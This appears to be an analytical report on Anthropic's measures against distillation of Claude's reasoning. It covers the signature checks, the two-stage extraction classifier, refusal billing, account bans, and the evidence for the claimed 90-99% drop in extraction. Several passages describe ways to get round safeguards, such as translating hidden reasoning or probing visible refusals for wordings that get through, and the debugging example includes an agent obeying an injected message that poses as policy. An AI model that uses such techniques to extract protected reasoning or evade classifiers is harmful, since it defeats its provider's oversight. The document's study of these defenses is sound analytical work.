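The first error in the table predates preserved thinking. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records an incident on 23 January in which valid signatures failed when customers mixed traffic between Anthropic's API and other cloud platforms. If unchanged code suddenly produces errors, it is worth checking Anthropic's status page before rewriting anything.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Fix |
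|---|---|---|
| 400 error that ends after "Invalid signature in thinking block" | The software shortened, altered or emptied the signature | Send the block back exactly as received |
| 400 error saying the block belongs to a different conversation | Something before the block changed | Undo the edit and append the new text instead. To continue at once, drop the blocks or remove them and retry once |
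| 400 error saying blocks in the latest message "cannot be modified" | The code rebuilt Claude's last turn or left out a redacted block | Send the whole turn back unchanged |
| Tests pass, but new customers get prefix errors | The tests use an older, exempt account | Set `prefix_mismatch_behavior` to "error" in the tests |
| Errors start after a move to Fable 5.2 | The exemption for older accounts no longer applies | Find the edits and replace them |
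| Errors start after a conversation returns from an older model | The software deleted system messages from its history | Restore them, and leave them out only of requests to the older model |
| `prefix_binding_mismatch` in every response | The code edits the history each time, and "drop_block" hides the error | Compare consecutive requests and remove the edit |
| `model_binding_mismatch` after a switch | The new model can't read the earlier blocks | Nothing to fix. Keep sending the full history |
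| `organization_binding_mismatch` | The blocks came from an account that isn't linked | Link the accounts, or accept the loss |
| Cache reads fall to zero without an error | The system prompt, tools, thinking setting or effort level changed | Keep them constant, and change effort through a system message where the model allows it |
| 400 error that mentions `tool_choice` | The request forces a tool call | Use "auto" with an explicit instruction |
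| 400 error after adding `block_binding` | Sonnet 5.5 is set to "between_tools", or thinking is off on Haiku 5.5 | Use adaptive thinking, or remove the failing blocks in the application |

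## How Anthropic screens requests and bans accounts

A customer can leave a conversation unchanged, pass every check on its thinking blocks, and still ask Claude to write out the reasoning it just used. Anthropic uses a separate AI system, the extraction classifier, to catch these requests. Anthropic also charges for some of the requests it blocks, and limits or bans accounts that repeatedly send such requests.

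### The extraction classifier

许 reports that the classifier has two stages and that in October it covered Anthropic's main commercial models, including Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The classifier has blocked several newer techniques, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside particular tags. A filter that looked only for exact copies of the hidden text would miss a translation.

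许 does not explain what each stage does, but Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage design for a different safeguard, meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. An earlier version more than halved successful jailbreaks in tests with human attackers, but it needed 50 percent more computing power. Anthropic then added a lightweight classifier that screens every exchange and sends only the ones it flags to a slower, more accurate classifier. The first stage can flag many harmless requests because flagged requests are checked again, not refused outright. The extraction classifier probably works similarly, though Anthropic may have divided the work between its stages differently.

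Opus 4.8 is not on 许's list. *Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic help page for developers, also omits it from the models with classifiers that can decline a request. Opus 4.8 therefore seems to lack these classifiers as well as the prefix and account checks.

### What a refused developer receives

When the classifier blocks a request, the API returns a normal response with no answer in it. Shortened to the fields that matter here, it looks like this:

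```json
{
  "content": [],
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": {
    "type": "refusal",
    "category": "reasoning_extraction"
  }
}
```

The full response also contains an explanation in plain English, which Anthropic may reword at any time, so software should read the category instead. As of November, there were five categories:

| Category | What the request could involve | Charged if refused before any output |
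|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware, exploits and other cyber harm | No |
| `bio` | Dangerous biological methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Reproducing Claude's internal reasoning in the answer | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of Anthropic's usage policy | No |

Some refusals have no category at all, and Anthropic says this is normal.

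The response to a refused request has an HTTP success code, so monitoring that counts errors will miss it. In a batch, a refused request has the status "succeeded". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes these refusals, which only a classifier produces and which have the stop reason "refusal", from other failed requests. The API returns a 400 error when a request fails its input checks, and Claude itself may decline a request in ordinary text.

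Classifiers also run while Claude is writing, so a refusal can arrive partway through an answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text.

For most categories, the developer can have another Claude model answer instead, which Anthropic calls fallback. If a developer sets `fallbacks` to "default", the API picks a model suited to the category. Developers can also name up to three models or write their own retry. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted replacements for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Sonnet 5 as the only one for Sonnet 5.5. A fallback credit refunds the cost of storing the conversation in the second model's cache. Developers who write their own retry have to claim the credit within five minutes.

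Anthropic recommends no fallback model for `reasoning_extraction`, so with the default setting the refusal stands. Anthropic doesn't explain why it recommends none. A less capable model couldn't read the original model's thinking blocks, but it might reveal its own reasoning in reply to the same prompt, which a distiller could still collect.

### Asking for an explanation instead

Most of these refusals come from prompts that ask Claude to put its thinking in the output. Many developers wrote such prompts for older models that had no separate reasoning phase. The wording may be in a system prompt, a tool description or a skill (a reusable set of instructions), where the application's users never see it.

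Anthropic still lets developers ask for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result, or a summary of what Claude did. The shop's help desk could change its prompts like this:

| Likely to cause a refusal | What to ask for instead |
|---|---|
| Fill in a scratchpad section before answering the customer | Answer, then explain in two sentences which rule of the returns policy applies |
| A `trace` field for Claude's reasoning in the JSON output | An `evidence` field with the order date and the relevant line of the policy |
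| Keep a running log of your thoughts while checking the order | List the lookups you made and what each one found |
| Repeat your reasoning in full | No prompt needed. Set display to "summarized" and read the thinking block |

With the alternatives, Claude gives the reasons that support its answer but leaves out how it arrived at it. To answer the customer with the kettle, the shop needs to know that the thirty-day limit has passed and that faulty goods are an exception. It doesn't need the three interpretations of the policy that Claude may have tried first, though a distiller would want them.

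After a refusal, Anthropic usually advises developers to clear the conversation or remove the turn that caused the refusal, since the API will otherwise keep refusing. `reasoning_extraction` is an exception because the developer needs to change the prompt. If the cause is in the system prompt, clearing the conversation would lead to the same refusal at the first message. If a reworded request still fails, the developer can contact Anthropic's support team with the request's ID.

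### The June dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic introduced the `reasoning_extraction` category with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, basing it on the ban on reverse engineering in its terms of service. In *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, a guide from the same day, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told developers that automated checks blocked requests in three areas: offensive cybersecurity, biology and life sciences, and extraction of the model's summarized thinking. They called these checks deliberately conservative.

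These refusals were visible. If a developer named Opus 4.8 as the fallback, the response identified Opus 4.8 as the model that answered and marked where it took over.

Another safeguard on Fable 5 limited the model's help with developing frontier models, the most capable AI systems, without notifying the user. This was the safeguard that drew protest, and Anthropic made it visible within days. The mid-June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists `frontier_llm` as a separate category from `reasoning_extraction`, with its own visible refusal. The launch guide had not included `frontier_llm` among the blocked areas.

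The two safeguards cover different requests, but many reports confused them. WinBuzzer, for example, described the quietly downgraded requests as suspected distillation. The mistake is understandable because both safeguards are aimed at competitors, and a lab that distills Claude might trigger either one. But an engineer can ask for help with the training code for a large new model without asking for Claude's hidden reasoning. A teacher who asks Claude to show all its thinking on a sum probably has no plans to train a model.

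The protesters had a good case. A developer who gets a refusal can reword the request, switch models or complain. If Anthropic secretly makes the answer worse instead, the developer may take it for the model's best work, pay full price for it and draw false conclusions from any test that includes it. But by making the safeguard visible, Anthropic gave up an advantage against distillers, who can use visible refusals to learn which wordings get through and to keep degraded answers out of their training data.

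### What a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent means

许 reports that the extraction classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, close to that of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. By the standard definition, this means that fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests would trigger a refusal by mistake. The share of refused requests that are real extraction attempts also depends on how many attempts there are and how many of them the classifier catches.

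Suppose Claude receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are extraction attempts, and the classifier blocks 90 percent of those, or 900. If it also blocks exactly 0.1 percent of the 999,000 legitimate requests, that adds 999. Of the 1,899 blocked requests, 53 percent are legitimate.

In general, let $p$ be the share of requests that are extraction attempts, $c$ the share of attempts that the classifier catches, and $f$ the false-positive rate. The share of blocked requests that are legitimate is

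$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + cp}$$

With $c$ at 90 percent and $f$ at 0.1 percent, the result changes greatly with the number of attempts:

| Attempts per million requests | Attempts blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 10% |

Anthropic's figure is an upper limit, so the false-positive rate may be lower. At 0.01 percent, the classifier would block only about 100 legitimate requests in the middle row, or a tenth of the total.

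Two stages make a low rate affordable. Suppose the first stage flags 5 percent of legitimate requests and 96 percent of attempts, and the second confirms 2 percent of the flagged legitimate requests and just under 94 percent of the flagged attempts:

| | Extraction attempts | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by the cheap first stage | 960 | 49,950 |
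| Blocked after the second stage | 900 | 999 |

The more compute-intensive classifier examines only about 51,000 of the million requests. The first stage alone would block fifty times as many legitimate requests as the two stages together.

Wrongful refusals will also be concentrated among some customers, because an application sends the same system prompt with every request. An application whose prompt has a scratchpad section may have nearly all its requests refused, while most others never see a refusal. If the mistakes were spread evenly, an agent that makes 40 requests would have about a 4 percent chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

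Such an application might not count towards the 0.1 percent. Anthropic defines the `reasoning_extraction` category by what the request asks for, regardless of the developer's purpose. It warns that benign work can also trigger a refusal in each of the other four categories, but it gives no such warning for this one. If Anthropic counts a harmless request for a reasoning log as a correct detection, the rate understates how many well-meaning developers are affected.

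### Charging for blocked requests

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for refusals that contain no output, according to its *Claude Platform* release notes. Fable 5 launched a week later under this rule, and its refusals also didn't count towards a customer's rate limits (the maximum use allowed in a given time).

Anthropic partly reversed the policy on 24 September. If a classifier blocks a request before any output and the category is `bio`, `frontier_llm` or `reasoning_extraction`, the customer now pays the model's normal rates. Refusals in other categories are still free unless Claude has already started answering, in which case the customer pays for the input and the text received so far. By November, every refusal also counted towards the rate limits.

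The stated purpose is "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". When refusals are free, a distiller can try thousands of wordings and pay only for the ones that work. Suppose each attempt sends 5,000 input tokens to Fable 5.1, and a successful one returns 6,400 tokens of output. A success costs 37 cents and a refusal costs 5 cents. If the classifier catches 90 percent of attempts, each success comes with nine refusals, which add 45 cents:

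| | Refusals free | Refusals charged |
|---|---|---|
| One successful attempt | $0.37 | $0.37 |
| Nine refused attempts | $0 | $0.45 |
| Cost per success | $0.37 | $0.82 |
| Cost of 100,000 successes | $37,000 | $82,000 |

The charge more than doubles the price of stolen reasoning in this example. But $45,000 is a small sum for a company that trains large models, so the charge is more likely to discourage careless mass attempts than a well-funded lab. The charge becomes more effective as the classifier improves. At a catch rate of 99 percent, each success would come with 99 refusals, which would add $4.95 to its cost.

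Developers can object that they now pay for Anthropic's mistakes, because a customer whose harmless request is blocked is still billed for an empty response. Charging for blocked requests targets distillers no better than the classifier does. In the earlier example, with the same 5,000 tokens per request, legitimate customers would pay about $50 for their 999 refusals and distillers would pay $45 for their 900.

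Anthropic says in its release note that it charges only in categories with "low volumes of false positives", while 许 gives the condition as a false positive rate below 0.1 percent. The two aren't quite the same, because a low rate can still produce many wrongful refusals if there are enough requests. According to 许, Anthropic also acknowledged that the charge affects legitimate users who trigger a safeguard by accident.

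For most customers the amounts are tiny, but long conversations and automatic retries can make them noticeable. A customer whose agent sends 100,000 uncached input tokens to Fable 5.1 pays a dollar for an empty response. If the agent resends the request to the same model, it will usually get another refusal, and the customer will pay another dollar. With fallback, the customer pays for both the refused request and the second model's answer. Developers can avoid most of this by setting their software to stop and report when it receives a `reasoning_extraction` refusal.

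It would be fairer to refund refusals that turn out to be mistakes, or to charge for refusals only after an account's first few. Either policy would leave most of the cost on distillers, who need many attempts, but the second would also give every new fraudulent account a few free tries.

### Limits and bans on accounts

A single refusal is weak evidence that a customer is distilling Claude, since about half of the refusals in the example are mistakes. Repeated refusals are much stronger evidence, because an ordinary account would average 0.1 wrongful refusals over 100 varied requests, while a distiller would average 90 refusals over 100 extraction attempts. So it makes sense to base penalties on repeated attempts, and 许 reports that accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get tighter usage limits.

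An application with an old scratchpad prompt could produce the same pattern as a distiller. Tighter limits are milder than a ban in that case, because the developer can fix the prompt and keep the account. New accounts also face the prefix check from the start.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. That total could represent only a few campaigns, because the three that Anthropic described in February involved about 24,000 accounts.

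How quickly Anthropic bans accounts matters more than how many it bans. Zhipu allegedly sent over 3 million exchanges through 273 accounts in ten days, or about 11,000 per account. That averages 46 an hour, so an account banned after two hours would have sent about 92. At that pace, Zhipu would have needed nearly 33,000 accounts to send the same total. A distiller that expects quick bans could need fewer accounts by sending requests faster. 许's figure also covers only some of the banned accounts, and a few fast bans would do little if the typical account survived for weeks.

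Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports an overall fall in extracted reasoning tokens of 10 to 100 times, to which bans and limits contribute. Distillers can respond by moving to another company's model, so Anthropic urged other developers, platforms and companies that run models for customers to build similar defenses.

If a company resells access to Claude and one of its customers is a distiller, banning the company's whole account can also cut off customers who did nothing wrong. On 20 October, eight days after the announcement, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let resellers tell Anthropic which end customer each request is for. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer alone. Since 21 October, resellers have been able to look up which of their customers are restricted or banned, and they can ask to join a beta program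 that sends them automatic notices.

User profiles help honest resellers, who have a reason to identify their customers accurately. A proxy service that hides distillers' traffic among other requests has no such reason, and it can invent any customers it registers. Anthropic still has to find and ban the whole network behind such a service.

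## Judging the claim that extraction fell by 90 to 99%

Anthropic's estimate covers the reasoning tokens that customers it identified as distillers extracted from Claude. Reuters quotes the company as saying that this number is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", which is a fall of 90 to 99 percent. Distillers would still get ten times as much reasoning after a 90 percent fall as after a 99 percent fall.

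Anthropic has also described the result more loosely. It wrote in the post that harvested data fell, and in the post's description for search engines that "the rate of distillation" fell by more than 90 percent. Either would be a bigger achievement than a fall in extracted reasoning tokens, because labs could extract far fewer of those tokens and still use Claude as before to grade answers or write practice tasks. The narrower claim about reasoning tokens is more plausible because the measures mostly protect reasoning.

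Extraction has very likely fallen. The checks on thinking blocks make certain ways of recovering reasoning fail outright, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts. It is much less certain how far extraction has fallen and how much the fall matters.

### The evidence behind the estimate

Anthropic says its estimate rests on "early evidence" and that the progress came in "recent months". To make the estimate, it had to decide which customers were distillers, count the reasoning they obtained, and choose two periods to compare. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), a short report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, repeats the percentage without giving totals, dates or a method. Outsiders need a total to convert the percentage into an amount of text, and dates to judge whether the earlier period was typical.

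More is public about how Anthropic finds distillers. In February, Anthropic said it had built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to detect distillation in API traffic, and tools to spot accounts that act together. A request for a careful data analysis looks harmless on its own, but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. These are sensible signs to look for, but they probably work best on large and careless campaigns.

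Any evidence on how all the measures work together covers two weeks at most. When Anthropic published the estimate on 12 October, the prefix check was six weeks old, charges for blocked extraction requests had resumed 18 days earlier, and the account check was two weeks old.

Two weeks is a short period to compare because distillers work in bursts. Anthropic's summer counts for DeepSeek and Zhipu cover 14 and 17 days, so a comparison could easily set a busy fortnight against a quiet one. One large customer can also dominate the total. Alibaba accounted for about four-fifths of the roughly 190 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to five labs in its September threat report. If Alibaba had finished collecting data in July, the total would have fallen by about 80 percent without any new defense. Exchanges aren't reasoning tokens and the five periods differ, so this example doesn't explain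 Anthropic's figure. But Anthropic can't use the ratio alone to rule out that a large distiller stopped on its own. It would need monthly counts for each campaign, including whether the distiller was still trying.

### Extraction that Anthropic doesn't detect

Anthropic can count only the extraction it finds. The percentage drop it calculates is correct only if it finds the same share of all extraction before and after, because then the share cancels out of the ratio.

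Let $r$ be the detected extraction after the measures as a fraction of the detected extraction before them. Let $d_0$ be the share of all extraction that Anthropic detected before, and $d_1$ the share it detected afterwards. The fraction of extraction that really remains is

$$R = r \times \frac{d_0}{d_1}$$

The detection shares in this table are invented:

| Share detected before and after | Real fall if Anthropic measures 90% | Real fall if Anthropic measures 99% |
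|---|---|---|
| 40%, then 80% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 80%, then 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 80%, then 40% | 80% | 98% |
| 80%, then 8% | 0% | 90% |

The share of extraction that Anthropic detects may have fallen or risen. Bans remove the accounts that are easiest to recognize, so the remaining distillers are likely to be harder to detect. Proxy services can help them hide, partly by sending some requests through other companies' cloud platforms. On the other hand, Anthropic has been working on detection all year, and its counts rose steeply between February and September. If it now detects a larger share of the extraction, the real fall is bigger than the measured one.

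Detection would have to get much worse to cancel out the whole improvement. If Anthropic now caught only a tenth of the share of extraction it caught before, a measured fall of 99% would still mean a real fall of 90%, though a measured fall of 90% would mean no real fall at all. Anthropic could narrow the uncertainty by having people examine a random sample of accounts, including ones its classifiers had cleared, to estimate how much extraction it misses.

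### Distillers who go elsewhere, and data they already have

A distiller who gives up on Claude and collects the same reasoning from another company's model counts as fully stopped in Anthropic's figure. Zhipu allegedly did something similar when it dropped Fable and took its cybersecurity solutions from another US lab. That is only one case, and it involved Fable's cyber safeguards rather than the protections for reasoning, but it is direct evidence that a lab will switch teacher models when one becomes inconvenient.

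OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation to extract protected reasoning from OpenAI's models. The earliest activity OpenAI found dates from the first week of July, two months before Anthropic introduced the prefix check, so the check can't be why the operators targeted OpenAI. But anyone who already has a working operation against a second provider can easily switch to it.

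How much this matters depends on whether the concern is Anthropic's business or safety. Anthropic's commercial position improves if distillers copy a competitor instead. But the danger it describes, of powerful models with weak safeguards, shrinks only if distillers get less from all the leading labs combined. Nobody has published an industry-wide count of extraction.

The measures also don't affect data that distillers collected earlier. A lab that spent the summer saving readable traces can keep training on them without sending Claude any more requests. In February, Anthropic said it had detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so there is a delay between collecting data and launching a product. The quality of a Chinese model released in November or December 2026 therefore wouldn't prove whether the October measures had worked. It could depend on traces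 collected earlier, and also on the lab's computing power, its own data and its skill at reinforcement learning. The effect on rival models may take months to appear, and it will be hard to separate from other changes in that time.

### From fewer tokens to less learning

If distillers extracted 10 billion reasoning tokens before the measures, and the average trace has 10,000 tokens, they would have had a million traces. Over a similar period, they would get 100,000 traces after a 90 percent fall and 10,000 after a 99 percent fall.

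Even 10,000 traces is ten times the number used in *s1*, where 1,000 carefully chosen traces nearly doubled a student model's score on a mathematics competition. But 10,000 is about a sixtieth of the 600,000 reasoning samples that DeepSeek used for its broader student models. The remaining traces could therefore improve one kind of problem-solving, but are probably too few to copy Claude's broader skills.

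The answer also depends on the starting amount, which is an assumption here. The table applies the same percentages to some of the campaigns Anthropic has alleged. It assumes that every exchange produced one full trace, which overstates the number of traces because many exchanges served other purposes.

| Starting point | Traces before | After a 90% fall | After a 99% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February allegation | 150,000 | 15,000 | 1,500 |
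| The 10-billion-token example | 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| MiniMax, February allegation | 13 million | 1.3 million | 130,000 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 15.1 million | 1.51 million |

For a campaign of Alibaba's size, the difference between 90 and 99 percent may not matter much, since a million and a half traces would be plenty for most purposes. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic, so the example's starting point of 10 billion could be far too low. If distillers had been extracting a trillion reasoning tokens, a 99 percent fall would still leave them with that same 10 billion.

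What a student learns usually falls more slowly than the number of traces. As a simple model, suppose every tenfold increase in the number of traces $N$ adds 4 points to a student's benchmark score:

$$\text{gain} = 4 \log_{10} N$$

If a million traces add 24 points, 100,000 add 20 and 10,000 add 16, then losing 90 percent of the traces removes a sixth of the benefit, and losing 99 percent removes a third. Real training doesn't follow such a neat curve. The benefit leveled off early in *s1*, but for long tasks with many tools it may keep growing with much more data.

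The effect on distillers also depends on which traces they lose. If most of the traces they still get come from older models such as Opus 4.8, the effect is larger than the drop in the number of traces suggests, because they no longer learn from the strongest model. The effect is smaller if they can use their remaining access for the hardest and most useful questions.

Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make up for much of the weakness of poorer traces, which further complicates the comparison. To find out how much the measures weaken a distiller's model, Anthropic could train one student model on the amount of reasoning that distillers used to get and another on the amount they get now, give both substantial reinforcement learning, and compare their scores. The published comparison between full traces and summaries tests the effect of the kind of text rather than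 the amount.

### The bioweapons comparison and Anthropic's caveats

杨 reports that Anthropic considers the protections about as robust as the ones that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. Robustness here means how hard the protections are to defeat, which is separate from their low rate of false positives.

If each attempt succeeded or failed by chance, equal robustness would help more against distillers, because they need so many successes. Suppose each system misses one attempt in a hundred. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer about biology would need 100 attempts on average, while a distiller who wants 10,000 traces would need a million, and every failed attempt would give Anthropic another chance to notice the account. In practice, though, a technique that works once will often keep working until Anthropic blocks it, and a distiller who finds one can use it thousands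 of times before then. A large AI company can also fund a much longer search for such a technique than most people who want help with a weapon.

Anthropic itself cautions that no highly sophisticated and persistent attempt has yet tested the full set of measures, and that the gains may not last. The first caveat considerably weakens the comparison with bioweapons safeguards, because robustness matters most against determined attackers. It is also consistent with the timing, since by early October distillers had had two weeks to study the complete system, and many were probably still using methods they had developed for the old one. New defenses tend to look most effective before attackers adapt. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which suggests that some of these groups react quickly, although getting past a new check is harder than changing the model's name in a request.

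### What a test of a defense has to specify

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) that a claim about a defense means little unless it specifies what the attacker can do. They describe an attacker by its query budget $Q$ (the number of requests it can send), its data budget $D$ (the number of different questions it has available to ask) and its interface profile. The interface profile covers what the API accepts, what the company does to a response before sending it, and what the customer gets back.

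To show why this matters, they re-examined antidistillation sampling, a research method that changes a model's choice of words so that a student learns less from its text. Its inventors had sent the teacher each of 5,231 mathematics questions once and trained the student on all the responses, unaltered, so $Q$ and $D$ were both 5,231. In that test, the student lost about 40 percent of its accuracy and the teacher lost about 20 percent.

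Libon and colleagues repeated the test with more capable attackers against the same defense. Basic cleaning of the collected text recovered much of the student's lost performance without extra requests. When the attacker could send at least twice as many requests as it had questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest of the five settings tested. With a larger query budget and one more API input option, the student nearly recovered at all five. Anthropic has removed that option from its models since Opus 4.6.

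They also suggest a fairer minimum for the attacker's budget. Antidistillation sampling makes the teacher wrong more often, so honest customers would sometimes have to ask again. If customers need 1.4 attempts per question on average, a test should allow an attacker with 5,231 questions at least 7,323 requests. Otherwise, the attacker has less access than an ordinary customer.

Other researchers have found the same weakness in tests of these defenses. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling works much less well against a distiller who adapts, even one who can't collect new data. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (November 2026) notes that most studies still assume naive distillers.

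The specific results of the Zurich experiments don't apply to Claude, because they used small models and a defense that gives customers altered reasoning they can clean up, whereas Anthropic withholds the reasoning. But Anthropic's claim still needs to specify the attacker, and a single percentage doesn't do that. The estimate applies to whichever distillers were active in early autumn, with the accounts, money and techniques they had at the time.

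The estimate also combines the effects of measures from two of their three categories. Bans, usage limits and charges for blocked requests reduce a distiller's query budget, while hidden reasoning, the extraction classifier and the checks on thinking blocks change the interface. Anthropic has no influence over the third category, the data budget, because distillers bring their own questions. If bans caused most of the fall, a distiller could undo much of it with more accounts and better disguises. More accounts of the same kind would help much less if the checks caused most of it. These two cases lead to very different expectations for the next year, but a single ratio can't be used to tell them apart.

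Libon and colleagues recommend retesting a defense whenever the API changes. Anthropic's rules became stricter in November with Fable 5.2, so the October figure may understate the protection for that model. It could also overstate the protection if distillers have adapted since October.

### OpenAI's test of reasoning extraction

OpenAI has published a figure that looks even better, a fall of 99.6 percent. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports the results of an internal red-teaming benchmark, in which OpenAI attacks its own models to find weaknesses. Attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0 percent of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra.

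It would be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI's defenses work better than Anthropic's. OpenAI measured how often an attempt succeeds, and Anthropic estimated how much text distillers obtained. The two are related by

$$T = A \times s \times L$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens extracted, $A$ the number of attempts, $s$ the share that succeed and $L$ the average number of tokens from each success. OpenAI's benchmark measures $s$ for a chosen collection of attacks. Anthropic's figure is about $T$ for the distillers it found, and it can fall because any of the three factors fell.

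Suppose distillers make a million attempts and each success yields 10,000 tokens. The first two rows use OpenAI's success rates, and the others show what distillers might do next:

| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Tokens extracted | Fall from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 million | 54% | 5.4 billion | None |
| After, with the same behavior | 1 million | 0.2% | 20 million | 99.6% |
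| After, with ten times as many attempts | 10 million | 0.2% | 200 million | 96.3% |
| After, with a new technique outside the benchmark | 1 million | 20% | 2 billion | 63% |

The last row describes the main weakness of any fixed benchmark. Developers can improve a model against the attacks they know about, but real attackers will look for others. Measuring a very low rate precisely also takes many attempts. If the benchmark had 500 attempts, a rate of 0.2 percent would mean one success, and the true rate for such attacks could be as high as about 1 percent.

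Unlike Anthropic's estimate, a benchmark lets OpenAI run the same attacks on two models, so the result doesn't depend on whether a large distiller was active that month, and undetected accounts can't distort it. But it doesn't measure how many people are trying to extract reasoning, how many OpenAI has banned, or how much reasoning has leaked. The change between the two models may also have several causes. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's API now drops protected reasoning if someone edits an earlier message, much like Anthropic's prefix check, and that additional classifiers screen the model's output.

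OpenAI treats resistance to reasoning extraction and detection of campaigns as separate measures of progress in its post. Anthropic's estimate would be easier to judge if it were divided in a similar way. If Anthropic published the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on Opus 4.8 and on Fable 5.2, outsiders could see how much harder it has become to extract reasoning through a single account. Monthly token counts would show whether distillers had found a way around that difficulty.

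## What users and researchers lose when reasoning is hidden

Hiding Claude's reasoning from distillers also hides it from customers who only want to know what their software did. OpenAI describes a model's protected reasoning as its internal record of working through a task, and warns that extracting it can reveal information missing from the final answer. A shop trying to find out why its software issued a wrong refund may need that information.

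According to 许, Anthropic admits that its defenses burden legitimate customers, some of whom have to update their software or pay for requests blocked by mistake. The harm from not being able to read the reasoning is harder to measure.

### Debugging an agent that went wrong

Suppose the shop lets a Claude agent look up orders and issue refunds. One night it refunds twelve kettles that customers bought more than thirty days earlier. The log shows that the agent looked up each order and then called the refund tool, which fits several different mistakes. The developer can test each one by changing a single thing and running the requests again:

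| Possible cause | What to change in the rerun |
|---|---|
| The agent read 03/10 as 3 October instead of 10 March | Write the month as a word |
| It counted thirty days from delivery, not from purchase | Remove the delivery date |
| It took a vague complaint as a report of a fault | Replace the complaint with a plain refund request |
| It obeyed a customer's message that posed as shop policy | Delete that message |

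The full reasoning would probably settle the matter in minutes, because the agent likely wrote down the date it read or the rule it applied. A summary might omit that detail. The default setting returns no reasoning text, and turning on summaries helps only with later requests.

Reruns take longer, but they are better evidence of a cause. If the refunds stop once the month is a word, the date format was very probably to blame, whatever the agent wrote about it. Rare faults are the difficulty. If a fault appears in a share $q$ of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

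$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a fault appears in 2 percent of runs, the developer needs 149 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. After making a change, the developer needs about as many clean runs to be reasonably sure that the fault is gone. Testing all four changes would take about 600 runs. At 12.8 cents of output per run, as in the earlier Opus 5.5 example, the output would cost about $76, and input would be extra. An agent that works for hours before it fails would cost far more to rerun, and the developer would also have to restore the order database to its earlier state.

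O'Shei, writing about OpenAI's similar limits, is more worried about agents that are still running. He concedes that the chain of thought isn't always reliable, but argues that it often gives the first sign of an autonomous process going wrong. Without it, a faulty process runs longer before anyone notices, and people may lose the chance to stop a destructive action. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself considers reasoning a potentially richer signal for monitoring than actions and final outputs alone.

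Anthropic responds that summaries and progress updates remain available. These help when an agent states a bad plan, but it may write no update before a harmful tool call. Checking tool calls protects better against a single destructive act, because the developer's software receives each call before running it and can ask a person to approve it. O'Shei's objection still holds for harm that builds up through ordinary-looking steps, since each of the twelve refunds would look normal to someone approving them one at a time.

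The shop can recover part of what it lost by adding a short `reason` field to the refund tool, where the agent gives the purchase date and the rule it applied. Anthropic allows requests for brief explanations like this. The shop's software could check the date against its database before issuing a refund, and would catch the misread date on the first kettle refund. But the field covers only the mistakes the developer anticipated.

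O'Shei also argues that customers should see these tokens because they pay for them. Payment alone is a weak reason, since customers benefit from the reasoning through better answers. His argument is stronger when it concerns waste. If Claude uses 4,000 tokens on an irrelevant part of the returns policy, a developer who sees only the token count won't know to cut that part from the prompt.

Anthropic points out that preserved thinking can save money, because the API can reuse its cache more often when the history is unchanged. This is a good answer to developers who complain about having to stop editing their conversations, but it doesn't answer O'Shei, because the cache would work just as well if customers could read the reasoning.

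### Keeping an audit record

Claude Code saves a log of each session on the user's computer. When Patrick McCanna (2026) looked for Claude's reasoning in his logs, he found no text, only a 600-character signature that Anthropic holds the key to decrypt. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, he advises readers to know this before promising anyone an audit trail, and compares the summaries that Claude Code can display to an image that has lost data in conversion.

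The title of McCanna's post is slightly overstated, because Anthropic does tell developers that they see only a summary. He complains that the disclosure is easy to miss. His more serious point is that a company can be responsible for an agent's decisions but unable to read its own records of them. Only Anthropic, which made Claude, can read the evidence if Claude was at fault.

A team can still record a good deal:

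| Record | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, tool definitions and messages | The information and instructions Claude had | Which of them affected the decision |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent did, and in what order | Whether it understood the results |
| Answers and short explanations | The reason Claude gave | Whether that was the real reason |
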